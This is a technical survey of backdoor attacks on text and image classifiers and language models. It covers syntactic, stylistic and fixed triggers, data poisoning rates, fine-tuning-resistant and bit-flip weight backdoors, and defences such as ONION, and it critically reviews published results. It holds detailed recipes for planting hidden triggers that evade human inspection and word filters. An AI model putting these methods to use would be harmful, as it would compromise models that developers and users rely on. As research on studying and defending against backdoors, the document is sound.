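# Syntactic, Style and Input-Dependent Backdoor Triggers, and All-to-X Attacks

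## Backdoor attacks, and how their triggers and targets vary

A backdoor attack plants a hidden behaviour in a machine-learning model during training. The backdoored model works as its users expect on ordinary inputs, but when an input contains a trigger, a feature the attacker picked in advance, the model gives the output the attacker chose. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) introduced the attack on neural networks. Since then, it has usually targeted classifiers, models that assign each input to one of a fixed set of classes. According to *Backdoor Learning* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), the threat arises whenever developers do not fully control training, for instance because they train on someone else's dataset or adopt someone else's model.

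### A sentiment classifier and an image classifier

In *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems*, Dai and Chen (2019) attacked a model that labels film reviews positive or negative. They began with 10,000 training reviews, half positive and half negative. They inserted the sentence "I watched this 3D movie" at a random point in each of 100 negative reviews, changed the labels to positive and added these reviews to the training set. Then they trained an LSTM, a neural network that reads text word by word, in the normal way. When they inserted the same sentence into test reviews, the model classified 81.96% of them as positive. With 200 poisoned reviews, it classified 96.76% as positive. The model trained with 100 poisoned reviews classified 84.35% of unaltered reviews correctly, compared with 84.50% for a model trained without poisoned reviews, so checking its accuracy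 would not have revealed the attack.

Gu and colleagues built an equally simple image version with MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Their trigger was one bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in the original images. They copied some images of one digit, lit the pixel, labelled the copies as another digit and retrained the network. For each of the 90 ordered pairs of digits, the network gave the attacker's label to at least 99.91% of the triggered test images, and its error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. They then attacked a street-sign model, using a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. The model classified 90.3% of the marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. It made the same mistake, with 95% confidence, on a photograph of a real stop sign with a Post-it stuck to it.

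The network learns the backdoor because training only reduces error on the examples it receives, including the poisoned ones. No clean image contains the bright pixel, so the clean data doesn't contradict the link between pixel and label, and the network can fit both the clean and the poisoned examples. In the digit model, Gu and colleagues found first-layer filters that responded specifically to the trigger.

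### The formal description and its measures

The training set consists of pairs (x, y), where x is an input and y is its true class. The attacker chooses a trigger function T, which turns a clean input x into a triggered input T(x), and a target map G, which gives the class G(y) that the attacker wants the model to predict for a triggered input whose true class is y. The attacker replaces some pairs (x, y) with (T(x), G(y)), and the model is then trained as usual on the mixture. In the film-review attack, T inserts a sentence and G(negative) = positive.

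In *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures in Natural Language Processing Models*, Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023) split the quantity that training minimises into the loss (a measure of error) summed over the clean pairs and the loss summed over the poisoned pairs. Reducing the clean sum keeps the model accurate, while reducing the poisoned sum trains it to produce the target when the trigger is present.

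Papers differ on whether altered examples replace their originals in the training set or are added alongside them. *Hidden Killer* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2021) defines poisoning as replacement, whereas Gu and colleagues and Dai and Chen added altered copies. The choice has little effect on the poisoning rate. For example, Dai and Chen's tables count 500 copies added to 10,000 reviews as 5%, though they make up 4.8% of the enlarged set.

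The main measure of an attack is its attack success rate, the share of triggered test inputs that the model classifies as the attacker intended. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, define it for a single target class and count only test inputs that do not already belong to that class. For a general target map the same idea reads

attack success rate = Pr[ f(T(x)) = G(y) | G(y) ≠ y ],

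where f is the trained model. The condition matters. In a balanced two-class test, a model that ignored the trigger completely would still put most inputs of the target class where the attacker wants them, and without the condition it would score close to 50%. Even with the condition, zero is the wrong baseline. When Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, inserted their trigger words into negative sentences and ran a model without any backdoor, it called 4.2% of them positive. Those were ordinary mistakes, and the formula counts them as successes.

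Clean accuracy is the backdoored model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger, and it measures how well the backdoor is concealed. In the setting of Gu and colleagues, a buyer accepts a model only if its accuracy on a private validation set reaches some threshold. That set contains no triggers, so a backdoored model with high clean accuracy passes.

The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker has altered, and it serves as a proxy for the resources an attack requires. *Mithridates* (2023), a study of how well training pipelines resist backdoors, considers data gathered from many users on moderated platforms, where the resources an attacker needs grow roughly in proportion to the amount of data compromised. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret without the poisoning rate. For example, Dai and Chen's five-word trigger sentence worked 57.52% of the time at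 a poisoning rate of 0.5% and 99.27% of the time at 3%.

In all the attacks described so far, the poisoned examples have wrong labels, such as a hostile review marked positive or a 3 marked as an 8. This is a weakness because wrong labels show up on inspection. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) also notes that such an attack presumes access to the labelling process. Turner and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 clean images, then used it to rank 50,000 training images, 100 of them poisoned, by how badly each label fitted its image. About 20 of the poisoned images were among the 300 or so worst fits.

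A clean-label attack avoids this by altering inputs and leaving their labels correct. With a single target class, the attacker applies T only to examples that already belong to that class. When Turner and colleagues restricted the BadNets attack to correctly labelled images, it mostly failed, with only one class exceeding 50% success even at 25% poisoning, because the model could classify those images by their content without using the trigger. They then made the poisoned images slightly harder to recognise before adding the trigger, so that the trigger became easier to learn than the content. They did this either by blending the images towards another class with a generative model or by applying small adversarial perturbations (pixel changes computed to raise a classifier's error).

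The trigger at test time can also differ from the one in training. Turner and colleagues trained with a faint pattern and tested with both that pattern and a bold one. They reasoned that an attacker may have to hide the trigger only from people who inspect the training data.

### What the attacker controls

Some backdoor attackers can only supply training data, while others also control the training process. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a benchmark that implements 20 backdoor attacks, uses this distinction as one of its main ways of sorting them. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017) describes the data-only case, in which the attacker slips a few examples into the training set and has no direct access to the learning system. Dai and Chen worked under the same restriction.

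The attacker in *BadNets* has more control than one who only supplies training data. A customer specifies the network's architecture and hands the training to an outside firm, which may alter the data, change the learning rate or even set the weights by hand, provided the finished model passes the customer's accuracy test. This control was of some use even when the trigger was a single bright pixel. In some of their digit experiments, Gu and colleagues had to change the step size and batch size before training would converge, which an attacker who only supplied data could not have done.

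Kurita and colleagues studied an attacker who controls an early stage of training and then loses control. The attacker publishes a pre-trained language model, and a victim downloads it and fine-tunes it, that is, trains it further on clean data for a particular task. Fine-tuning can overwrite the backdoor. To prevent this the attacker adds a penalty to the loss whenever the gradient of the poisoning loss points against the gradient of the fine-tuning loss:

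L_P(θ) + λ · max(0, −∇L_P(θ) · ∇L_FT(θ)).

Here θ stands for the model's weights, L_P is the loss on the poisoned task, L_FT is the loss the victim will minimise, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The attacker does not need the victim's own data, since L_FT can be computed on a similar dataset. With IMDb film reviews as the stand-in, simple poisoning got 14.5% of the trigger-bearing sentences misclassified after fine-tuning, and the penalised version got 99.8%. The penalty helped less with Yelp or Amazon reviews, where simple poisoning reached 100% too and the penalty raised clean accuracy by a point or two.

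For the triggers described later in this report, the two attackers differ mainly in when they can choose T. An attacker who only supplies data must choose it before the victim starts training, while one who controls training can adjust T and the model to fit each other.

### Fixed triggers, and how ONION catches inserted words

The early triggers were all fixed, meaning that the attacker added the same thing to every input. In images this was a pixel, a corner pattern or a sticker, and in text it was a sentence, as in Dai and Chen's reviews, or a rare word. Kurita and colleagues used the five strings "cf", "mn", "bb", "tq" and "mb" and put between one and thirty of them into each text, depending on its length. They chose rare strings because a common word such as "the" would set off the backdoor on unrelated inputs and give it away, and because fine-tuning on clean text would soon overwrite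 its association with the target label. Adding "cf" to one scathing review raised the model's confidence that it was positive from 0.10% to 100%.

A reader would stumble over "cf" in the middle of a sentence, and so does a language model. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, built a defence on this. It relies on perplexity, a number that is high when a language model finds a text improbable and low when the text reads naturally. Before a sentence reaches the suspect classifier, ONION computes its perplexity p₀ with the language model GPT-2. It then deletes each word in turn and computes the perplexity pᵢ of what remains. The suspicion score of word i is

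fᵢ = p₀ − pᵢ,

the amount by which the sentence improves when the word goes. ONION removes every word whose score exceeds a threshold and passes the rest to the classifier. The defender needs neither the training data nor any knowledge of the trigger.

ONION gives the inserted string "mn" a score of 148.78 in the poisoned review "Nicely serves as an examination of a society mn in transition", and gives "tq" a score of 211.49 in another. The scores don't perfectly separate triggers from ordinary words. In an unpoisoned review, "soccer" scores 86.90, slightly above the 86.88 of an inserted "mb". On SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, ONION found about three quarters of the rare-word triggers used against BERT, a widely used language model. The attack succeeded 18.12% of the time when ONION removed the trigger and every time when it missed. Averaged over the five attacks and three datasets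 that Qi and colleagues tried, ONION lowered attack success by 56 percentage points and clean accuracy by about one point.

ONION was less effective against inserted sentences. In the same BERT model on SST-2, it cut the success rate of rare-word triggers by 59.7 percentage points, but that of a fixed sentence by only 24.4, from 100% to about 76%. This is probably because ONION checks one word at a time, and removing a single word from a fluent sentence rarely makes the text more fluent.

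ONION relies on the trigger being text that can be removed. Qi and colleagues conceded that it would struggle against triggers that insert nothing, such as sentence structure. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) reports that one such attack on news articles still had a success rate of at least 98% after ONION was applied.

### Choosing the trigger and choosing the targets

An attacker can vary T and G separately, and most of the attacks in this report differ from the early ones in either T or G. There are four main options for T.

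| Trigger | What T does | What the triggered inputs share |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Adds the same word, sentence or image pattern to each input | The added item itself |
| Syntactic | Rewrites each sentence to fit one grammatical template | A sentence structure |
| Stylistic | Rewrites each text in one style, keeping its meaning as far as possible | A manner of writing |
| Computed per input | Derives a new pattern or wording from each input | The procedure that produced it |

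Syntactic and stylistic triggers change different words in every text, but all the triggered texts share one abstract property. For example, an attacker might make each sentence open with a subordinate clause, so that "The film bored me" becomes "When I saw the film, it bored me", and "The cast saves a weak script" becomes "Although the script is weak, the cast saves it". A filter that looks for a telltale word would find none, but a parser would assign both results the same top-level structure, and a person who knew what to look for could describe the trigger in a sentence. Qi and colleagues, who proposed the syntactic trigger in *Hidden Killer*, call syntax a "more abstract and latent feature" than concrete words.

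A neural network can also compute a trigger for each image from the image itself. The trigger is a faint pattern, and the patterns for two images may have nothing visible in common. The victim model learns the regularity in how the pattern depends on the input. A defender who suspects a syntactic trigger can count sentence structures in the training data, but has no comparable list of candidates to count when the trigger is the output of an unknown function.

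The target map G can vary independently of the trigger. In an all-to-one attack, every triggered input goes to a single class. In an All-to-X attack, one trigger sends different groups of source classes to X different targets. Gu and colleagues tested the extreme case in 2017, with a map that sent each digit to the next one up. Their backdoored network failed to give triggered images the assigned labels 0.56% of the time on average, and its error on clean images was slightly lower than the original network's.

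MNIST is an easy dataset, and many targets make the task harder in principle. With one target, a model that detects the trigger can ignore the rest of the image, but with several it must also work out what the image shows, because the target depends on the true class. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping*, kept the trigger as plain as any in *BadNets*, a white square three pixels wide, and changed only G. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 0.2% of the training data poisoned, the attack's success rate fell from 87.8% with one target to 43.8% with ten.

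## Sentence syntax as the trigger

To use a sentence structure as a trigger, an attacker needs an automatic way to put arbitrary sentences into that structure. *Hidden Killer* (Qi et al.) uses an existing neural network for this. Its trigger function T passes a sentence and a syntactic template to the network, and the rest of the attack is ordinary data poisoning.

### Templates and the paraphraser

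A parser divides a sentence into nested phrases, which form a tree with the whole sentence at the top and the individual words at the bottom. A syntactic template keeps only the top two layers of that tree. For "I like apples.", the full tree, written as a string, is S(NP(PRP))(VP(VBP)(NP(NNS)))(.), and the template is S(NP)(VP)(.). This template describes a sentence (S) made up of a noun phrase (NP), a verb phrase (VP) and a full stop. Sentences with entirely different words and lengths can share the same template.

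The borrowed network is SCPN, the syntactically controlled paraphrase network, which Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues (2018) built in *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks* to find rewordings that make ordinary classifiers fail. They used more than 50 million paraphrase pairs, each made up of an English sentence and a machine translation of its Czech counterpart into English. They parsed both sentences in each pair, then trained the network to produce the second sentence when given the first sentence and the second's parse tree.

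Few users could supply a complete tree for a sentence that doesn't exist yet. When Iyyer and colleagues gave SCPN only a template, it often lost the meaning of the input and wrote short, formulaic sentences. So they trained a second network to expand a template into a full tree, which SCPN then follows. They used the twenty most frequent templates in the corpus.

SCPN's output is uneven. Crowdworkers rated 100 paraphrases produced from templates and judged 62.3% to be grammatical paraphrases, 19.3% ungrammatical paraphrases and 18.3% not paraphrases at all. Only 51.6% of template-driven outputs exactly matched the requested template when parsed. Iyyer and colleagues call exact matching a harsh test because many of the misses differ by a single phrase, but the match rate matters for a backdoor that uses the template as its trigger.

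### Making the poisoned sentences

Qi and colleagues first parse every sentence in the training set, count how often each template occurs, and choose the rarest of SCPN's twenty templates. SCPN was trained on many examples of all twenty, and a rare template appears in few clean sentences whose labels could contradict the attacker's. On all three of their datasets, the rarest template was S(SBAR)(,)(NP)(VP)(.).

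They then pick training sentences at random and have SCPN rewrite each one to fit the template. One of them is "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer.", which becomes "when you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure." The symbols of the template match the parts of the new sentence in order:

| Symbol | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| S | The whole sentence | The whole sentence |
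| SBAR | A subordinate clause | "when you see a child suffer" |
| , | A comma | The comma |
| NP | The subject of the main clause | "there" |
| VP | The main verb and what follows it | "is no pleasure" |
| . | The closing full stop | The full stop |

The template does not fix the conjunction. Other poisoned sentences in *Hidden Killer* open with "if", "because", "as" or "that".

Qi and colleagues discard paraphrases with repeated words, a common fault in SCPN's output, and those to which GPT-2 assigns a very high perplexity. They give the rest the target label and train the victim model on them together with the remaining clean data. To set off the backdoor later, the attacker runs a new input through SCPN with the same template.

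### Attack results

The experiments covered three classification tasks. SST-2 has 6,920 training sentences from film reviews, labelled positive or negative. OLID has 11,916 social-media posts, labelled offensive or not offensive, and AG's News has 108,000 news items in four topics. The target classes were "positive", "not offensive" and "world". Qi and colleagues attacked BERT and a BiLSTM, an LSTM that reads the text in both directions. They tested BERT both right after the poisoned training and after further fine-tuning on clean data, as Kurita and colleagues had done.

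These are the attack success rates in per cent, next to those of inserted rare words:

| Dataset | Trigger | BiLSTM | BERT | BERT after clean fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Rare words | 94.05 | 100 | 99.89 |
| SST-2 | Syntax | 93.08 | 98.18 | 91.53 |
| OLID | Rare words | 98.22 | 100 | 99.35 |
| OLID | Syntax | 98.38 | 99.19 | 99.03 |
| AG's News | Rare words | 95.96 | 100 | 94.18 |
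| AG's News | Syntax | 98.49 | 99.92 | 99.52 |

The attack reduced clean accuracy only slightly. For BERT without further fine-tuning, accuracy fell from 92.20% to 90.93% on SST-2 and by less than half a percentage point on the other two datasets. The syntactic trigger performed worst on SST-2, the smallest dataset, and Qi and colleagues suspect that models need more examples to learn an abstract feature than to learn a word.

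Qi and colleagues used high poisoning rates, which they chose to maximize attack success while lowering clean accuracy by less than two points. The rates were 20% for the BiLSTM and for BERT, and 30% for BERT with clean fine-tuning. Dai and Chen's inserted sentence had needed only 3% for a similar success rate, though on a different model and dataset. Poisoning 20% or more of the training data is hard for an attacker who can only supply data, though it hardly matters to one who controls training.

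A later replication found the backdoor much less durable. In *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs*, Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi (2025) planted the same template in BERT and fine-tuned the model on clean SST-2 data. The backdoor then made the model classify 41.73% of negative sentences as positive, compared with the 91.53% Qi and colleagues had reported. Chapagain and colleagues used a different split of the data, with 60,570 training examples, almost nine times as many as Qi and colleagues. The extra clean training could well have weakened the backdoor further, but the two set-ups differ in too many ways to be sure.

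### Whether readers notice

Syntactic triggers are attractive because a person reading the data may miss them. Qi and colleagues tested this on SST-2. For each kind of trigger, they mixed 40 poisoned sentences with 160 normal ones and asked three annotators to mark each sentence as human-written or machine-altered, with the majority deciding. They scored the annotators by F1, which combines the share of poisoned sentences found with the share of flagged sentences that were actually poisoned. Out of 100, annotators scored 72.50 on inserted rare words and 86.77 on inserted sentences, but only 9.90 on syntactic paraphrases. They caught 29 of the 40 sentences with rare words and about two of the 40 paraphrases, based on these scores and the F1 for normal sentences.

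This is good evidence that a single poisoned sentence doesn't stand out among film-review snippets, many of which are odd anyway. It is weaker evidence that poisoning would go unnoticed in a whole training set. One in five of the sentences the annotators saw was poisoned, but they judged sentences one at a time and didn't know what the poisoned ones had in common. Someone who read only the positive reviews in a training set with 20% poisoning would find that unusually many begin with "when" or "if".

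Automatic measures disagree about the quality of syntactic paraphrases. Qi and colleagues report an average perplexity of 186.72 for their syntactic sentences, lower than the 224.36 for normal ones, and fewer grammatical errors than in sentences with inserted words. The perplexity is lower partly because the filter had removed the worst sentences. Hou, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Invisible Textual Backdoor Attacks based on Dual-Trigger*, tested syntactic paraphrases on the same three datasets and found more grammatical errors in them than in texts with inserted words. They also measured how similar each paraphrase was in meaning to its original. The average scores were 0.17 on SST-2, 0.08 on OLID and 0.05 on AG's News, where they treat 0.8 as high agreement.

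Scores this close to zero suggest that the rewrites kept almost nothing of the original, unless the texts were paired incorrectly. The examples point to the first explanation. SCPN turned "he seems to want both, but succeeds in making neither" into "as he seems to want, he's in trying and changing", and "over and over again" into "when you get back, it's over". Some rewrites also change the sentiment, which makes it less clear what the success rate measures.

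### Template frequency

Qi and colleagues tested their rule of choosing the rarest template by attacking BERT on SST-2 with six templates that differed widely in frequency and measuring the results on the validation set.

| Template | What it describes | Share of training sentences | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S(NP)(VP)(.) | A plain statement | 32.16% | 88.90% | 86.64% |
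| NP(NP)(.) | A noun phrase alone | 17.20% | 94.23% | 89.72% |
| S(S)(,)(CC)(S)(.) | Two clauses joined by a conjunction | 5.60% | 95.01% | 90.15% |
| FRAG(SBAR)(.) | A subordinate clause alone | 1.40% | 95.37% | 89.23% |
| SBARQ(WHADVP)(SQ)(.) | A question opening with a word like "why" | 0.02% | 95.80% | 89.82% |
| S(SBAR)(,)(NP)(VP)(.) | A subordinate clause, then a statement | 0.01% | 96.94% | 90.35% |

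Success rises steadily as the template gets rarer, which supports the rule, but most of the gain comes from avoiding the most common template. Success rises by less than three points between a template found in 17.20% of the 6,920 sentences and a template found in about one sentence.

The first row is evidence that BERT did not simply learn the template. If it had answered "positive" whenever it met S(NP)(VP)(.), it would have misclassified most of the clean negative sentences with that structure, which make up about a third of all clean negative sentences. Since roughly half of all the sentences are negative, clean accuracy would have dropped by something like 14 points. It was less than four points lower than with the rarest template. BERT therefore seems to have distinguished SCPN's plain statements from human ones, presumably by other marks that the paraphraser leaves, such as stock phrases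 or a narrower vocabulary. SCPN's frequent failure to produce the requested template also supports this explanation, since many of the poisoned sentences may not have had the structure.

### The probing study

Qi and colleagues proposed that the models differed because a model that encodes syntax better learns a syntactic trigger more easily. They tested this with a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property of a sentence from a frozen model's internal representation of it. If the probe does well, the representation contains information about that property. They used SCPN to rewrite half of SST-2, then trained a probe on each of the three victim models to tell the rewritten sentences from the unchanged ones.

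| Model | Probe accuracy | Attack success, SST-2 | Attack success, OLID | Attack success, AG's News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM | 78.4% | 93.08% | 98.38% | 98.49% |
| BERT | 96.58% | 98.18% | 99.19% | 99.92% |
| BERT after clean fine-tuning | 93.23% | 91.53% | 99.03% | 99.52% |

Qi and colleagues write that attack success is proportional to probe accuracy and that this proves their conjecture. On SST-2, the dataset they used for the probe, the models rank differently on the two measures. The BiLSTM has by far the lowest probe accuracy but a higher success rate than the fine-tuned BERT. The rankings do match on OLID and AG's News, but the three models' success rates on each dataset are within 1.5 points of each other, while their probe accuracies span 18 points.

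Even a perfect match would have been weak evidence with only three models. The probe also measures something other than syntax, because it separates SCPN's output from human sentences, and any trace of the paraphraser would help it. All three models had already been trained on poisoned data, which trains a model to separate these same two groups, so good probe accuracy could as easily be a result of the backdoor as a condition for it. A simpler explanation for the fine-tuned BERT is that clean fine-tuning left the feature in place but weakened its link to the label "positive". That would lower the success rate without lowering the probe accuracy much, which is the pattern on SST-2.

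More direct evidence suggests that backdoored models respond mainly to a few conjunctions at the start of a sentence, followed later by a comma, rather than to a parse tree. *Defense Against Syntactic Textual Backdoor Attacks with Token Substitution* (Li, He and colleagues, 2024) takes a poisoned sentence of the form "when ..., ..." that a backdoored model classified as positive, and replaces its content words with plainly negative ones. The model still classified the sentence as positive as long as "when" and the comma remained. *SynGhost* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2024) examines attention scores in a backdoored BERT, which indicate how heavily the model weights each word. The scores were high for the opening "when" and the punctuation, and low for words such as "bad" and "boring", whereas a clean model gave more weight to the emotional words.

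### Planting the trigger outside task training

*Hidden Killer* assumes that the attacker can poison the data for the victim's own task. Two later attacks do not require this, because one takes place after training and the other before it.

*TrojText* (Lou, Liu and Feng, 2023) inserts a backdoor into a clean model that is already in use. The attacker knows the model's weights and their locations in memory, and changes some of them by flipping bits, which can be done with Rowhammer, a hardware technique from earlier research. Each flip takes effort, so the attacker tries to change as few weights as possible. The attacker has no training data, only a sample of texts similar to the model's expected inputs, and runs these through SCPN to produce triggered versions.

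He then looks for new weights that reduce two losses. The first concerns the model's answers:

L_L = λ_L · CE(F*(T(x)), y_t) + (1 − λ_L) · CE(F*(x), y).

F* is the altered model, y_t the target class and CE the cross-entropy, a standard measure of classification error. The two terms are the poisoned and the clean loss of any backdoor training. The other loss concerns the model's internal representations:

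L_R = λ_R · MSE(E*(T(x)), E(x̂)) + (1 − λ_R) · MSE(E*(x), E(x)).

E is the part of the model that turns a text into a vector, E* is the same part after the attack, and MSE is the mean squared difference. The clean sentence x̂ is the one that the original model places in the target class with the most confidence. The loss pulls the vector of every triggered sentence towards the vector of x̂ and keeps the vectors of clean sentences where they were. Lou and colleagues gave all the terms equal weight.

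To limit the changes, the attacker ranks the weights by the size of their accumulated gradients and adjusts only the top 500. After each pass through the data, he restores any weight that has moved by less than a set threshold. On AG's News, changing 500 weights in BERT gave 98.45% success and 92.28% clean accuracy, against 93.00% for the untouched model. With the restoring step, changing only 252 weights gave 97.57% success, but clean accuracy fell by about two more points. A simpler version, which used only L_L and picked its 500 weights from the last layer by an older method, reached 87.79% success. Two other language models, XLNet and DeBERTa, needed 372 and 277 changed weights for about 90% and 92% success.

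Lou and colleagues changed 151 weights in BERT and reached a success rate of 92.59% on SST-2. The clean models, without any changed weights, put 53.94% of the triggered texts in the target class on SST-2, 78.66% on OLID and 28.49% on AG's News. The SST-2 and AG's News figures are close to the target class's share of a balanced test set (a half and a quarter), so Lou and colleagues probably counted texts that already belonged to the target class. If so, the success rate on SST-2's negative sentences alone would be nearer 85%.

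That is still a large effect for changing 151 of roughly 110 million weights. Changing so few weights could hardly teach BERT to recognise a new feature, so the clean model must already have represented whatever distinguishes SCPN's sentences. This supports part of Qi and colleagues' explanation better than their own probe does, because the evidence comes from a model that had never seen poisoned data.

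*SynGhost* plants the trigger in a pre-trained language model. The attacker doesn't know what task the victim will use the model for, so can't choose a target class in advance. Cheng and colleagues used five syntactic templates, among them S(SBAR)(,)(NP)(VP)(.). They trained the model to place sentences with the same template close together in its internal space and sentences with different templates far apart, using a frozen copy of the original model as a reference to keep the representations of clean text in place. Once a victim has fine-tuned the model, each of the five clusters falls within the region of some class, and the attacker feeds in test sentences to find out which.

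Over 17 tasks, average success with BERT ranged from 85.20% to 99.96%. These rates are inflated relative to those of *Hidden Killer* because the target is whichever class a template produces most often, so even a template with no effect would score at least 50% on a two-class task. The 99.95% on AG's News, which has four classes, is therefore more impressive than the 90.36% on SST-2. Clean accuracy fell more than in the other attacks, by 4.38 points on SST-2 and by nearly 19 on one task that pairs questions with answers. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the small number of weights that they let the victim train, and report that the largest losses shrank to one or two points when the victim could train more.

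### Adding the subjunctive mood

Hou and colleagues combined the usual template with the subjunctive mood, which English uses for hypothetical situations. The two fit together easily because a hypothetical sentence often opens with a subordinate clause. They also replaced SCPN with a 72-billion-parameter language model, fine-tuned on 500 example pairs to do the rewriting. It turned the sentence that SCPN had garbled into "Were he to aspire for both, he'd find himself achieving neither in the end."

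Their victims were much larger than BERT: Qwen2-72B, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.2 3B, where the last part of each name gives the number of parameters in billions. On SST-2, with 30% of the data poisoned, the attack success rates were:

| Trigger | Qwen2-72B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax alone | 93.64% | 83.55% | 82.13% |
| Syntax and subjunctive | 99.67% | 99.18% | 99.78% |

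The improvement is mostly confined to SST-2. Syntax alone already exceeded 99.9% on AG's News with all three models, and it beat the combined trigger on OLID with the smallest model. The comparison also can't show that the mood caused the improvement, because the combined trigger's sentences came from a far better rewriter. The syntax-only attack trains on SCPN's sentences, which may lack the template and often make little sense. Separating the two causes would require using the same rewriter for both attacks.

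Hou and colleagues also describe the two features as triggers that work independently. They tested models trained on the combination with sentences that had only the subjunctive, and the attack succeeded on SST-2 between 86.55% and 89.07% of the time. But a subjunctive sentence in English usually contains a clause with "if" or "were", so these test sentences probably weren't free of the syntactic trigger. The same customised model also wrote them, so they would share the training sentences' habits of phrasing. Hou and colleagues don't report how often a clean model assigns such sentences to the target class. This matters because rewriting a review as a hypothetical can reverse its sentiment. In one example, a complaint that the action is tame became a remark on what might follow if it were not.

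### Syntactic triggers in larger language models

Qi and colleagues inferred from their probe that more powerful models might be more vulnerable to backdoors. The syntax-only experiments by Hou and colleagues don't settle the question. Success rose with model size, but they trained the largest model for five passes through the data, the middle one for four and the smallest for three, so training time increased along with size. All three models also fell short of the 98.18% that the far smaller BERT reached with less poisoned data.

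More recent work mostly uses the syntactic trigger to test defences, often with the original setup. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) again uses SCPN with the template S(SBAR)(,)(NP)(VP)(.), and poisons 10% of the training samples outside the target class. *ConfGuard* (2025) applies the template to models that generate text. The attacker's target there is a fixed sentence in the model's answer, such as one recommending a particular website, rather than a class label.

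Other studies have changed the rewriter or the template. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) uses GPT-4o to rewrite prompts, and its second template turns them into questions that open with a word such as "why" or "how". *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) backdoors Llama 3 8B by poisoning 5% of a set of harmful requests, with a template that calls for an adverb, a subject and a verb phrase. The rewritten request in its published example opens with an adverb, but it is a command without a subject, so it doesn't fit the template. It also asks for something different from the original request. A model could learn such a trigger as a particular kind of opening word.

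The term "syntactic" is also used more loosely now. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) compares "syntactically-triggered" with "semantically-triggered" backdoors, but it uses "syntactically-triggered" to mean triggered by explicit tokens, the kind of fixed trigger that *Hidden Killer* set out to replace. Its findings on "syntactic" triggers therefore do not apply to triggers based on sentence structure.

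## Writing style as the trigger in text classifiers

A syntactic template describes a single sentence, which limits its use as a trigger in longer texts. *ChatGPT as an Attack Tool* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tested the template from *Hidden Killer* on BERT models trained on Amazon, Yelp and IMDb reviews, which are four to twelve times as long as SST-2's sentences. The attack succeeded only 43% to 58% of the time. An attacker can apply a writing style throughout a text of any length. Style means habits of word choice and sentence construction that don't depend on what the text says. Few classification tasks depend on style, so in principle an attacker can change it without changing the correct label.

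### StyleBkd and its rewriter

Qi, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Style of Text!*, built an attack on this idea and called it StyleBkd. Its trigger function T is STRAP (Style Transfer via Paraphrasing), a rewriting model that Krishna, Wieting and Iyyer had published a year earlier. The usual obstacle to training such a model is that hardly anyone has written the same text in two styles, so there are no pairs to learn from. STRAP's designers made artificial pairs in three steps:

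1. They took sentences in a marked style, such as biblical English, and had a paraphraser based on GPT-2 rewrite them in neutral wording. Each neutral version forms a pair with its original.
2. For each style, they trained another GPT-2 model on the pairs in reverse, so that it learned to turn the neutral version back into the original.
3. To restyle a new sentence, they ran it through the reverse model for the style they wanted.

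Qi and colleagues tried five styles: the Bible, Shakespeare, Romantic poetry, song lyrics and tweets. To choose one as the trigger, they used STRAP to rewrite a sample of training texts in each style. They then trained the victim model to tell the rewritten texts from the originals, and picked the style it distinguished most accurately. This probing test resembles the one in *Hidden Killer*, but here it comes before the attack and guides it.

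They then restyled a random portion of the training texts, gave them the target label and trained the victim on the mixture. They worried that a model might fail to learn something as abstract as style, so they added a second term to the training loss:

L = L_t + L_a.

L_t is the ordinary loss on the classification task. L_a is the loss of an extra two-way classifier that predicts, from the model's representation of the text, whether each training example is poisoned. Reducing L_a forces the model to encode the style in that representation, where the main classifier can also use it. Only an attacker who controls training can add L_a.

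The experiments covered SST-2, AG's News and HateSpeech, a set of forum posts labelled hateful or clean. The victims were BERT and two smaller relatives, ALBERT and DistilBERT. These are the attack success rates in per cent, with biblical style as the trigger on SST-2:

| Dataset | BERT | ALBERT | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 94.70 | 97.79 | 94.04 |
| HateSpeech | 90.67 | 94.02 | 90.22 |
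| AG's News | 97.64 | 95.16 | 97.96 |

Rare-word and fixed-sentence triggers had higher attack success rates than StyleBkd, at least 99.6% in every case. They also reduced clean accuracy less, by at most 1.6 points, compared with 0.5 to 3.4 for StyleBkd. But the word filter ONION hardly affected StyleBkd.

Qi and colleagues tuned the poisoning rate separately for each attack and do not report the rates they chose, so their success rates are hard to compare with those of later attacks. In the same paper, they also used style transfer to fool models that had no backdoor, so some of the success in the table may not come from the backdoor.

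### Which styles work

The choice of style made a large difference for BERT on SST-2:

| Trigger style | Accuracy of the probing test | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Bible | 94.69% | 94.70% |
| Romantic poetry | 93.09% | 91.61% |
| Shakespeare | 92.64% | 91.94% |
| Lyrics | 92.59% | 91.49% |
| Tweets | 78.43% | 72.30% |

An attacker could have used the probing test to pick the best style and avoid tweets. The test is less useful for comparing the other styles, because the top four are within about two points of each other on the probe and about three on attack success.

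The tweet style probably worked badly as a trigger because SST-2's short, informal snippets already resemble tweets, which leaves STRAP little to change. *Large Language Models Are Better Adversaries* (You, Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2023) includes an example in which STRAP's tweet version of "routine, harmless diversion and little else" has exactly the same words as the original, so it gives the model no trigger to learn.

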